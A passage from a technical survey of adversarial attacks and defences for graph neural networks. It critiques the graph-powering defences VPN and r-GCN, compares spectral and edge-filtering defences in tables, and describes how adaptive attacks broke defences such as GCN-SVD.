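- SGC scores 79.4% on Pubmed when DICE changes 15% of the edges. Its clean accuracy is 78.9%, and it scores 73.1% at a budget of 10% and 69.1% at 20%.
- The plain GCN scores 57.5% on Pubmed at 30% DICE, after 68.2% at 25%. No other network falls by more than two points between those budgets, and 57.5% is also the GCN's figure for Citeseer at 30%.

The second entry makes the new methods look better than they should. Taken at face value, it puts VPN 9.6 points ahead of the GCN, although the lead at 25% was only 0.6 points.

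### A test of the leading eigenvectors

Jin and colleagues attribute VPN's accuracy and robustness to its leading eigenvectors. To test this, they rebuild the node features from only the leading eigenvectors, ten for Citeseer and five for each of the other graphs, and train an ordinary network without edges on the rebuilt features. They then attack the graph, recompute the eigenvectors, and test the trained network on features rebuilt from the new ones. VPN's eigenvectors give higher accuracy under attack than those of the comparison matrix.

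The comparison matrix is called the graph Laplacian in the text but labelled as the adjacency matrix in the figures. If the labels are right, the test compares a normalised operator with an unnormalised one. A GCN's own operator Â would have been the proper comparison, since it is less affected by hubs. A GCN also uses more than the first five or ten eigenvectors, so the test exaggerates how much the order of those eigenvectors matters.

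### Random graphs with known communities

The block-model experiment tests graph powering itself more directly. Jin and colleagues generated graphs of 4,000 nodes with two communities, ten graphs for each of five settings. The average degree within communities is 2.1 in every setting, and the average degree between communities ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, which is the hardest setting. Each node's only feature is its identity, so the edges contain all the evidence about the communities.

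On one graph from the easiest setting, clustering the nodes by the second eigenvector of a variable power operator of order 5 put 81% of them in the right community, with or without normalisation. The same method put only 51% in the right community when it used the adjacency matrix, the normalised Laplacian or a normalised power of the adjacency matrix. Theorem 3 requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, and the reported ratios run from 0.58 to 0.91, so the theory does not appear to apply here, although the results otherwise fit it well.

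The explanation probably lies in the ambiguous number 2.1. If it is the model's a, a node has only 1.05 neighbours in its own community. If 2.1 is the actual number of neighbours, as the term "average degree" implies, then a is 4.2. Doubling both a and b doubles the ratio ξ₂²/ξ₁:

| Average between communities, as reported | Reported ratio (2.1 is a) | Ratio if 2.1 is the number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
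| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

Jin and colleagues must have calculated the reported ratios as ξ₂²/ξ₁ with a = 2.1, because this formula reproduces them. The simpler ratio ξ₂/ξ₁ also gives 0.91 in the easiest setting, but in the hardest it gives 0.68, where they report 0.58. The graphs may still have had twice as many edges as the calculation assumes, for example if the program linked nodes with probability 2.1 divided by the community size.

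The 81% accuracy supports this second reading. If 2.1 is a, the largest connected component contains only about 18% of the nodes. An eigenvector cannot show which community a separate fragment belongs to, so even a perfect result on the largest component, with guesses elsewhere, would give only about 59% accuracy.

With 2.2 neighbours per node, the largest component contains about 84% of the nodes, and the same calculation gives an accuracy ceiling of 92%. An accuracy of 81% then means the eigenvector correctly classifies about 87% of the nodes in that component. All five settings would also lie above the threshold. The most likely explanation is therefore that the experiment is sound and the reported ratios are too low by a factor of two.

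The 51% for the normalised Laplacian is harder to interpret. In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, this operator did fairly well on graphs of the same size closer to the threshold, where the task should be harder. The disconnected fragments may explain the poor result, since the second eigenvector may only separate one of them from the rest. Keeping only the largest component would show how much of the gap between 51% and 81% the fragments account for.

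### Reach and labels on the block model

Jin and colleagues also trained networks on these graphs, using labels for 4, 20 or 40 nodes (0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the total). VPN was the best network overall and reached 87% with 20 labels. They attribute this to its spectral separation, but its wider reach could produce much the same result.

On these graphs, the first layer of a GCN has a separate row of weights for every node. Training fits a node's row to the labels only if the node is within two steps of a labelled node, and the prediction for a test node uses only the rows of nodes within two steps of it. A two-layer GCN can therefore learn nothing useful about a test node more than four steps from every labelled node. With 2.2 neighbours per node, about 42 nodes are within four steps of a labelled node, including itself, so 20 labels cover at most 21% of the graph. If the GCN classifies all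 the covered nodes correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is about 60%.

For a two-layer VPN of order 3, the limit is 12 steps, which is enough to cover most of the largest component. VPN would have a large advantage here even if its eigenvectors were no better. Label propagation, a simple method that passes labels along edges through the whole graph, would be a useful control, but Jin and colleagues report it only for the citation graphs. They also set aside 1% of the nodes for validation, so at the lowest label rate a network learns from 4 labels while another 40 help decide when training stops.

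The eigenvector result does not depend on labels, so it remains the best evidence that powering improves spectral separation. But it involves no attack, and its operator gives distant nodes much more weight than the one in the citation experiments and apparently involves no pruning. Pruning by features could not work on these graphs anyway, because the features of any two nodes are equally far apart.

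The experiments therefore do not test unpruned graph powering against edited edges. A natural next step would be to run DICE and a gradient-based attack on the block-model graphs, where the threshold predicts how many random edits can be made before the communities become undetectable.

### Running time and replication

Jin and colleagues measured running time on a small Facebook network. Powering the graph to order 2 raises the share of node pairs joined by an edge from about 5% to 92%. A plain GCN took 6.0 seconds, r-GCN 6.7 and VPN 7.2, compared with 18.1 for RGCN. Powering therefore adds little running time at this size, and they leave larger graphs to future work.

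No one appears to have independently replicated the results for VPN or r-GCN, and no later benchmark appears to include either method. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) ranks ten defences, but not VPN. It lists an "R-GCN", which is most likely Zhu and colleagues' RGCN rather than r-GCN.

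## Choosing among other spectral defences

Many other defences also change how a GCN mixes features, but they rely on different parts of the attacked graph. GCN-SVD keeps the components with the largest singular values, Mid-GCN passes the middle frequencies, and EvenNet uses only nodes an even number of steps away. Simpler defences remove edges between dissimilar nodes instead of filtering the spectrum.

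### Keeping the largest components

GCN-SVD comes from Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*. Before training, the defender replaces the adjacency matrix with its best approximation of rank r:

A_r = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here σ₁ to σᵣ are the r largest singular values, and the u and v are the matching singular vectors. The defence approximates the feature matrix in the same way.

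The assumption, as *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) puts it, is that Nettack and Metattack disturb the components with small singular values but not those with large ones. This is plausible because the adjacency matrix of a single edge has two singular values of 1, while that of a hub with 100 neighbours has two singular values of 10. A scattered false edge therefore mostly affects the small components. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) adds that communities keep a real graph close to low rank, and that edges between communities raise the rank. Its defence, Pro-GNN, learns a new adjacency matrix during training and pushes it to be sparse, low-rank and close to the original.

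But many real edges look just like false ones. Two papers that cite only each other also have singular values of 1, so the truncation deletes their link. A hub with its neighbours has rank 2, so an approximation that keeps the hub's two components keeps all the hub's edges, including any false ones. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) suggests that high-degree nodes often dominate low-rank approximations. It offers this as one possible explanation for why two ways of choosing which nodes to label helped against attacks, but stopped helping when the defender used a low-rank graph.

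The assumption about attacks is also disputed. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TopFeaRe* that Metattack raises the mid-ranked singular values most, so a rank high enough to preserve accuracy may also keep part of the attack. An attacker can also give the edits a larger singular value by concentrating them. Ten false edges at one node have a singular value of √10, about 3.2, compared with 1 if no two edges share a node. Mujkanovic and colleagues broke GCN-SVD with attacks designed for it.

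*GARNET* (2022) argues that low-rank methods produce dense matrices, which limits them to small graphs. A program can avoid forming these matrices by storing their factors and multiplying by them one at a time, as long as it doesn't need individual entries. Li and colleagues' spectral adversarial training truncates Â instead of A. This reduces the influence of hubs, but the leading components may then be tails or disconnected fragments.

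### Choosing a band of frequencies

Other defences keep all the eigenvectors and change the multipliers. Let N be the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops. Its eigenvalues μ lie between 1, for the smoothest component, and −1, for the most jagged one possible. The table gives each filter's multiplier. The mid-pass and even-order rows show the simplest filters of their kind, and the low-rank row shows the idea of GCN-SVD applied to N.

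| Filter | μ = 1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0 | μ = −0.5 | μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, N | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Low-rank, cut-off at 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mid-pass, I − N² | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Even-order, N² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fixed-point GCN, 0.8N + 0.2N² | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.6 |

The mid-pass and even-order multipliers add up to 1 in every column. Each filter therefore keeps exactly what the other discards, so they cannot both keep the safe components.

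**GCN-LFR.** Chang and colleagues, who had earlier built GF-Attack, proposed this defence against poisoning attacks in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021). They proved that low-frequency components resist edge changes better if their eigenvalues lie in a certain interval. GCN-LFR trains an ordinary GCN together with an auxiliary network that relies on these components, which transfers some of their robustness to the GCN.

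By the approximate formula, adding an edge between nodes i and j changes an eigenvalue μ by at most (1 + |μ|)(uᵢ² + uⱼ²) / uᵀDu, where u is the corresponding eigenvector. For eigenvector entries of a given size, this limit is twice as large at either end of the spectrum as in the middle, so low-frequency components are not all equally exposed.

*GARNET* describes a method by Chang and colleagues, evidently GCN-LFR, whose running time grows with the square of the number of nodes.

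**Mid-GCN.** Mid-GCN (2023) is based on the observation that attacks move the middle eigenvalues least, which the same limit supports. But stable eigenvalues do not guarantee stable eigenvectors, and the middle of the spectrum may hold little useful signal. In the 4,000-node block-model graph, the community component has μ ≈ 0.91, so the filter I − N² would keep only 17% of it.

Khan and colleagues also worry about lost structure, but in their tests on clean graphs, Mid-GCN is less accurate than a plain GCN only on Pubmed and more accurate on the other four graphs. They also object that training becomes unstable as the network gets deeper, because the largest eigenvalue of its propagation matrix grows. They report no experiments with deeper networks, and the simple filter I − N² would not have this problem, since its multipliers never exceed 1.

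**EvenNet.** This 2022 network uses only even powers:

w₀I + w₂N² + w₄N⁴ + …

It learns the weights w. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and a share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class. Then N multiplies the class signal by 2h − 1, which is 0.6 if h is 0.8 and −0.6 if h is 0.2. A network trained on a graph with h = 0.8 would therefore swap the classes on a graph with h = 0.2. N² multiplies the signal by 0.36 on both graphs. The multiplier is positive even when h is 0.2 because most of a node's neighbours belong to the other class, and most of those neighbours' own neighbours belong to the node's class.

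Using N² protects against an attack that reverses the pattern, but not against one that only weakens it. If false edges lower h from 0.8 to 0.7, the multiplier for N falls by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, while the multiplier for N² falls by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.16. Using N² also works poorly with many classes. On a graph with seven equal classes and no edges within a class, a two-step walk ends in the starting class about 17% of the time, barely more than the 14% expected by chance.

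As with graph powering, an isolated false neighbour does little harm, but a well-connected one brings in all of its own neighbours. EvenNet is also more flexible than it appears in the table, since it becomes the mid-pass filter when w₀ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

### The fixed-point GCN

The defence by Khan and colleagues, published in November 2025, starts from the filter

1 / ((1 + s)λ − sλ²)

where λ = 1 − μ is the frequency and s is a setting between 0 and 1. Applying this filter to the features X means finding an H that satisfies

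H = PH + X, with P = (1 − s)N + sN²

One could try to solve this by starting with a guess for H and repeatedly substituting it into the right-hand side. The network turns each substitution into a layer with learned weights W and V:

H′ = σ(PHW + XV)

Each layer looks two steps out and needs two multiplications by N, so the cost stays in the same range as an ordinary GCN's.

The derivation has a gap because the filter divides by zero at λ = 0, which is an eigenvalue of every graph. Without the learned weights, the repeated substitutions also would not converge, because P leaves the smoothest component at full size and X adds to it each time. This does no harm in a two-layer network, but the filter is better seen as inspiration for the network than as a description of what it computes. When s is above 1/3, the filter also rises again towards the highest frequencies. Khan and colleagues found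 accuracy fairly stable for s from 0.1 to 0.3 and chose 0.2.

The term XV may matter more than the filter. It feeds each node's own features, which edge attacks cannot change, into every layer. At s = 0.2, direct neighbours still get 80% of the weight in P, so the mixing is close to an ordinary GCN's. A test with s = 0 would show how much the second step adds, but the published range starts at 0.1.

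The next table gives accuracy on clean graphs and on graphs where Metattack changed 25% of the edges. Khan and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes and trained every network on the altered graph. "Jaccard" is Wu and colleagues' edge filter.

| Network | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 47.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
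| GCN-SVD | 80.6% | 52.1% | 70.7% | 57.2% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Jaccard | 82.1% | 60.8% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| RGCN | 83.1% | 50.5% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 68.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 85.4% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 69.0% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Mid-GCN | 84.6% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 69.1% | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| Fixed-point GCN | 84.8% | 77.6% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 88.3% | 86.9% |

The fixed-point GCN does very well here, although Pro-GNN matches it on Pubmed. Mid-GCN's results vary more. Under attack, it beats GCN-SVD and Jaccard by at least 12 points on Cora but loses to both on Pubmed.

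Khan and colleagues also point to a large lead on a two-class graph of GitHub users, but this is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. Every network except theirs and Mid-GCN scores about 73% whether the graph is clean or heavily altered, which suggests that these networks mostly predict the larger class. Khan and colleagues did not test any attacks designed against the fixed-point GCN.

### Averages that discount some neighbours

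Soft-Median-GDC, which Geisler and colleagues introduced in the same paper as PR-BCD, changes the average itself. It first spreads each node's links over a wider neighbourhood, using the diffusion matrix

α(I + (1 − α)Â + (1 − α)²Â² + …)

and keeps only the largest entries in each row. It then takes the median of each feature over the neighbourhood and gives less weight to nodes far from this median. Up to scaling, a node at distance c has its weight multiplied by exp(−c/T), where T is a setting.

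If five equally weighted neighbours have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9, their mean is −1 and their median is 1. With T = 1, the outlier's weight shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of each of the others', so the soft median is almost exactly 1. But if a node has only one real neighbour and one false one, both are equally far from the midpoint, so the median gives no basis for favouring the real one. The diffusion step is meant to help by including more nodes. The method relies on most of the weight in this wider neighbourhood being genuine, and a false edge to a hub can make that untrue.

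RGCN judges neighbours by their uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues give each node a mean m and a variance v for every hidden feature. A neighbour j gets the extra weight aⱼ = exp(−γvⱼ), and before the learned weights and the non-linear function, a layer computes

new mean = Σ aⱼmⱼ / √(d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ)
new variance = Σ aⱼ²vⱼ / (d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ)

where both sums run over node i and its neighbours. With γ = 1, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with a variance of 1 keeps 37%. For the final prediction, the network draws a random value from each node's distribution. The cost grows in proportion to the number of edges, as in other GCNs.

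The formula for a node's variance does not account for whether its neighbours agree, so an attacked node may not get the high variance that the defence is meant to give it. If the neighbours' variances are equal, two neighbours with means of 5 and −5 give a node the same variance as two with means of 5 and 5. A false neighbour gives the node a high variance only if the neighbour's own variance is high.

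Zhu and colleagues found that the first-layer variances of attacked nodes rise with the number of edits. But in their formula those variances depend on the nodes' own features, not on the edges, so the rise must come from retraining on the attacked graph. The weighting itself seems to help. When they added random edges to Cora, accuracy was higher with the weighting than without it, and the gap grew as they added more edges. Their tests against Nettack used only targets with more than ten edges, which are the easiest to protect.

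### Removing suspicious edges

The filter by Wu and colleagues is much simpler. It computes the Jaccard index of the two papers each edge connects and removes edges with low values. In their experiments, they removed only edges between papers with no words in common. On clean graphs, accuracy changed from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. These figures exclude unusually poor runs. Training took 8 seconds longer on Cora-ML and 4 seconds longer on Citeseer.

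The rule came from a small experiment in which a GCN learned a weight for every edge while training on a graph where Nettack had attacked one paper. The network classified the paper correctly and gave low weights to most edges between dissimilar papers. Deleting those edges achieved the same effect with less computation. Against Nettack, the filter raised accuracy on 40 chosen targets from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and to 77.5% on Citeseer.

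GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020, also compares neighbours, but by their hidden features at each layer of the network. It gives similar pairs more weight, drops very dissimilar ones and carries over part of each weight from the previous layer. The method works with features other than words, but Khan and colleagues object that estimating the importance of every neighbour takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

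**TopFeaRe.** To find a principled way to choose which edges to delete, Fan and colleagues model an attack as a disturbance of a dynamical system and search for a "critical state", an equilibrium to which the system returns. In practice, the defence scores each pair of nodes by a weighted sum of two similarities, one between their features and one between the sets of nodes within two steps of them. It deletes the edges with the lowest scores first, which changes the operator and lowers its rank.

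After each deletion, a check restores the edge unless at least one of two sums rises. For a node with K neighbours, the sums add 1/K and 1/F over those neighbours, where F is the total feature difference between the node and its neighbours. As published, the first sum is always K × 1/K = 1, so the result depends only on the second, which rises exactly when the deleted neighbour differs from the node more than the average neighbour does. This rule is sensible but doesn't need a theory of equilibrium. The defender also still has to choose a stopping point, a requirement that Fan and colleagues criticise in earlier filters.

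The pruning still gives good results. When Metattack changed 25% of Citeseer's edges, the pruning raised a GCN's accuracy from 45.6% to 66.5%, but it added only 0.4 points to Mid-GCN, which reached 63.5%.

**Pruning by a robustness score.** Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, uses eigenvectors to score the edges. The method trains a GCN, then builds a second graph that links nodes with similar hidden features. With L₁ for the Laplacian of the original graph and L₂ for that of the second one, it finds the vectors x for which

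xᵀL₁x / xᵀL₂x

is largest. These vectors differ strongly across original edges but little between nodes that the GCN considers similar. An edge gets a high score if its two ends have very different values in them, and the method removes the 20% of edges with the highest scores.

On Citeseer, this pruning lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. Wang then attacked both the pruned and unpruned graphs by joining papers that had similar hidden features but belonged to different classes. At attack sizes of 5% and 10% of edges, accuracy was lower on the pruned graph. At the strongest attack, it was 66.3% on the pruned graph and 66.2% on the unpruned one. Pruning alone therefore lowered accuracy as much as the strongest attack did. Wang also added the false edges after pruning, so the experiment could not show whether the score detects them.

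### What decides between them

The first thing to find out about a graph is whether neighbours tend to share labels. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, measured how attacks change the similarity of neighbours. Attacks link dissimilar nodes on graphs where neighbours are alike, and similar nodes on graphs where neighbours differ. On the second kind of graph, a similarity filter therefore keeps the edges added by the attack.

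Their results on Texas, a 183-node graph in which neighbours rarely share a label, illustrate the problem. On the clean graph, Jaccard beat a plain GCN by 8.6 points (55.0% to 46.4%), presumably because many of the edges it removed were misleading. After a poisoning attack changed 25% of the edges, the lead fell to 3.3 points. Low-pass filters have a similar weakness, since they assume that a node resembles the nodes around it. Even-order filters suit graphs like Texas better, at least when there are few classes.

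The choice also depends on the graph's density. On a sparse graph, deleting one edge can isolate a node, and a median over two neighbours is useless. Methods that use wider neighbourhoods draw on more evidence. On a dense graph, a filter can remove some real edges without doing much harm, but wider neighbourhoods soon cover most of the graph and each multiplication takes longer.

There is little evidence that density changes which defence works best. Cui and colleagues tested a dense graph of Amazon products, with about 31 neighbours per node, under the same kind of attack. Jaccard, GCN-SVD and RGCN scored 6 to 7 points higher than a plain GCN after the attack, but they had also scored higher on the clean graph. Their scores fell only 1 to 3 points less than the GCN's did.

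The choice of attack can reverse a comparison even on a single graph. Fan and colleagues changed 15% of the edges of Cora-ML with three attacks:

| Defence | Clean | Metattack | Projected gradient | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD | 82.7% | 78.6% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Jaccard | 84.2% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| TopFeaRe | 85.2% | 81.5% | 83.1% | 82.4% |

GCN-SVD is 8 points better than Jaccard under Metattack, but slightly worse under the other two attacks. Its advantage is also unreliable, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs when Metattack changed 20% of edges.

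The results on Pubmed also depend on the attack. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GCN-SVD and Jaccard beat a plain GCN by 7 to 8 points when Metattack changed 25% of the edges. Cui and colleagues used the same budget with Min-Max, an attack that alternates between updating the edges and the weights. Neither defence beat the GCN by as much as half a point, and the GCN had lost 23 points. The two tests differ in other ways, but each lead is over a GCN in the same test. An observation such as "attacks spare the large singular values" may reflect how Metattack works more than a constraint on all attackers.

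When node features are informative and neighbours mostly share labels, the Jaccard filter is a sensible baseline because it takes little computation and barely affects clean accuracy. A more elaborate defence should beat it on the same attacked graphs. Similarity filters need node features, so for graphs without them, the natural starting point is GCN-SVD or another filter that uses only edges.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it assumes |
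|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD | A rank | One decomposition; a dense matrix unless stored as factors | Attacks leave the largest components intact |
| GCN-LFR | Selected eigenvectors and a second network | Grows with the square of the number of nodes | Some low frequencies resist edits |
| Mid-GCN | A mid-pass filter | Two multiplications per layer in the simplest form | Middle frequencies are both stable and informative |
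| EvenNet | A maximum order | One multiplication per step | Nodes two steps apart tend to share labels |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Diffusion settings and a temperature | One diffusion, then distances in every layer | Most of the weight in a wider neighbourhood is genuine |
| Fixed-point GCN | The setting s and useful node features | Two multiplications per layer | Low frequencies and a node's own features are reliable |
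| Jaccard | Word features and a threshold | One pass over the edges | False neighbours have little in common |
| GNNGuard | Node features and a threshold | Similarities in every layer | False neighbours have dissimilar hidden features |
| RGCN | A variance for every hidden feature | In proportion to the number of edges | Harmful neighbours have high variance |
| TopFeaRe | Node features, two weights and a stopping point | Comparing nodes and their two-step neighbourhoods | False edges join nodes with different features and surroundings |
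| Pruning by robustness score | A trained GCN and a share of edges to remove | A second graph and its eigenvectors | High-scoring edges do more harm than good |

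## Testing a defence: attacks made for it and proven bounds

An attack can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, because a better attack may exist. Suppose a network classifies 80% of nodes correctly, and an attacker finds 100 edge changes that lower this to 65%. The lowest accuracy that 100 changes can cause is then 65% or less, so the attack gives an upper bound on robustness.

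A certificate proves that no set of changes within the budget can alter a given prediction. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on the network's worst-case accuracy. If they cover 40% of the nodes, the network classifies all of these correctly, and an attack within the same budget reduces accuracy to 65%, then the worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 65%.

Most published evidence for spectral defences comes from attacks designed against some other network. These attacks give an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and the bound is too high if the attack is weak.

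### Seven defences against informed attackers

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them into categories and built adaptive attacks against seven. They chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence in a category. The seven are the Jaccard filter, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND, which randomly erases node features during training and pushes the network towards the same prediction each time.

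They tested evasion and poisoning. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges, and attacks on single nodes could change up to twice the target's number of edges. For each budget, they kept the most damaging attack. They also retuned the defences and the plain GCN to withstand informed attacks better without losing clean accuracy, so poor settings do not explain the results.

To compare defences across budgets, they plotted accuracy against the size of a global attack and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. They stopped where the two lines meet, since beyond that point ignoring the edges gives higher accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

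The adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a plain GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. The results also varied between the two graphs. For example, GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

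The most effective edits also differed between defences. Edges to high-degree nodes worked especially well against GCN-SVD, while deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Attacks on an undefended GCN mostly add edges, so testing these three defences on graphs altered by those attacks would miss their weakness to deletions.

### The six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend this procedure for attacking a new defence:

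1. **Understand the defence.** A filter that removes edges before training calls for a different attack from an extra term in the training loss.
2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** The attacker can reuse edits that worked against a related network. For a single target, a brute-force search tries every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours, makes the most damaging one, and repeats. This requires no gradients and works against any network.
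3. **Run a gradient attack on the defended network.** A quick attack that computes the gradient once is enough for a first try. Stronger options are the projected gradient attack for evasion and Meta-PGD for poisoning.
4. **Repair the gradients.** Some defences contain steps that block gradients or make them unstable. The attacker replaces or removes these steps during the search, but tests the resulting graph on the complete defence.
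5. **Change the loss.** The attacker replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between classes, such as the tanh loss.
6. **Tune the attack.** Small choices matter. Metattack sometimes became stronger when its training loop used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

Designing an attack for a specific defence can take a lot of work, as it did for Pro-GNN. At first, the edits found by the projected gradient attack harmed Pro-GNN only if the defence trained from the same random starting point, so Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies of the network and picked one at random for each attack step. They also dropped a slow part of Pro-GNN's training loss and started Meta-PGD from edits that had already worked against a plain GCN. The attack needed all of these changes to succeed.

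### How GCN-SVD broke

Nettack works poorly against GCN-SVD because it uses its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes. Gradient attacks also work poorly, since the gradient of a singular value decomposition is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated which edges the approximation would keep.

Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the r leading eigenvectors of the clean graph. Its diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is the sum of the squares of node i's entries in those eigenvectors. For the search, they replaced the low-rank matrix of the attacked graph with

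(low-rank matrix of the clean graph) + (each edit multiplied by its weight Wᵢⱼ), where Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2

These weights depend only on the clean graph, so the attacker can compute them once and the gradient stays well behaved.

Edges between hubs get high weights, as a separate star shows. The hub's entry accounts for half of the squared length of each of the star's two main eigenvectors, so if the defence keeps both, Pᵢᵢ is 1 for the hub, 1/d for each of its d neighbours, and 0 for nodes elsewhere that the leading eigenvectors do not cover. An edge between two such hubs has weight 1, an edge from a hub to an uncovered node has weight 1/2, and an edge between two uncovered nodes has weight 0.

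The formula understates the danger of a new edge from the hub to an isolated node, because it gives the edge half strength while the real defence keeps it at full strength. This error does little harm, because the approximation only guides the search.

On Cora-ML, accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in two of the four settings, probably global poisoning and global evasion. Random guessing among seven classes would give 14%. In the global attacks, changing 2% of the edges was enough to push accuracy below 24%. The first working version of the attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the Jaccard filter.

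Entezari and colleagues had tested GCN-SVD against their own adaptive attack when they introduced the defence. Their attack took the edge changes made by Nettack and replaced the leading components of these changes with those of the clean graph. This produced a dense matrix of fractional edges, which no real attacker could create. Yet the attack did much less damage, which shows that an adaptive attack can still be weak.

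### When the attacker does not know the defence

One objection to testing a defence with attacks made for it is that real attackers rarely know the model, its weights and all the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for this reason. Ngo and colleagues go further and exclude attacks built around a defence's core mechanism from their benchmark, because they want to test cases where neither side knows the other's method.

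This choice makes a large difference for GNNGuard. With one changed edge per target, the benchmark's evasion attacks succeeded on 7–8% of Cora targets against GNNGuard and 26–32% against a plain GCN. On Citeseer, they succeeded on 3–5% and 23–35%, respectively. GNNGuard may therefore be useful against an attacker who prepares edits on an ordinary GCN, but it gives little protection against one who knows about it.

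Against GNNGuard, a naive attack that chooses edges by node degrees and features succeeded on 6% of targets in Cora and 5% in Citeseer. More sophisticated attacks clearly beat the naive one on a plain GCN but were hardly better on GNNGuard, apparently because their edits lost most of their precision when transferred to it.

Ngo and colleagues also ran the block-wise attack PR-BCD directly against defended networks and report only marginal differences from the transferred version. Knowing the defence may still help an attacker more than this result suggests, because running an existing attack on a new network is only the third of the six steps. GCN-SVD, for example, resisted ordinary gradient attacks until Mujkanovic and colleagues repaired the gradients.

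The strength of a transferred attack also depends on which defence it was made for. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested defences on graphs altered to attack other defences, and found that the attack made for a defence was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. Graphs designed to fool Pro-GNN also worked well against many other defences. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new methods. Failing the test shows that a defence is weak, but passing is only weak evidence that it is robust, because GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made for it.

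Transferred attacks occasionally do more damage than adaptive ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers, in which every node can draw on every other node. Changing 2% of the edges could halve accuracy on fake news detection. But for one of the five transformers, on a set of discussion threads, edits transferred from a GCN did more damage than the adaptive attack. A good evaluation therefore includes both kinds of attack and reports whichever result is worse for the defence.

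Recent papers have started to include such tests. *RGDM* (2026) proposes a defence that generates additional graph structure before training. In one test, Metattack changes 25% of the edges after the extra structure is in place, and the defence still outperforms the network it builds on. This attack bypasses the generator, so the test does not show whether edits to the original graph would degrade the generator's output. The paper says that gains at this one budget do not guarantee robustness to arbitrary attacks.

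*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that many defences fail because most rely on one property of false edges, such as dissimilar endpoints, which an informed attacker can avoid. The paper favours training a detector on many adversarial edges instead of choosing a property by hand. This makes attacks harder, but an attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the attack loss.

### A test protocol for graph powering

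Mujkanovic and colleagues list *Power up!* among the 49 defences but did not attack it, and Jin and colleagues did not test VPN or r-GCN against attacks designed for them. Unless someone has published such a test elsewhere, no one has measured how robust either network is to an attacker who knows the defence.

An evasion test of r-GCN would be easy. If it predicts with the ordinary operator Â, as seems likely, the projected gradient attack and PR-BCD work on it without changes. A poisoning test would be harder, because the attacker would have to differentiate through training on the powered graph as well.

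VPN needs more preparation, since shortest distances are whole numbers and have no useful gradient. Foth and colleagues solved a similar problem for a transformer that uses distances between nodes. Their stand-in for the network had to give the same output as the original on any graph whose edges are either present or absent, change continuously between such graphs, and add little computation.

Their stand-in gives an edge of weight w the length 1/w and interpolates between whole distances. For VPN, a pair at distance k + η, with η between 0 and 1, would get the entry

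(1 − η)θₖ + ηθₖ₊₁

where θₖ is the weight at distance k and any weight beyond the order r is zero. A new edge of weight 0.8 has length 1.25, so its entry is 0.75θ₁ + 0.25θ₂.

This has a drawback for VPN. At order 3, a new edge of weight 0.25 or less between distant nodes has a length of at least 4, so its entry and gradient are both zero. An attack that starts from the clean graph would therefore get no gradient for adding false edges, though it would get one for deleting real ones. One remedy is to start from edits that work against a plain GCN.

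Another remedy is to treat edge weights as probabilities. The probability that nodes u and v are at most two steps apart is

1 − (1 − w_uv) × (the product of 1 − w_ux·w_xv over all other nodes x)

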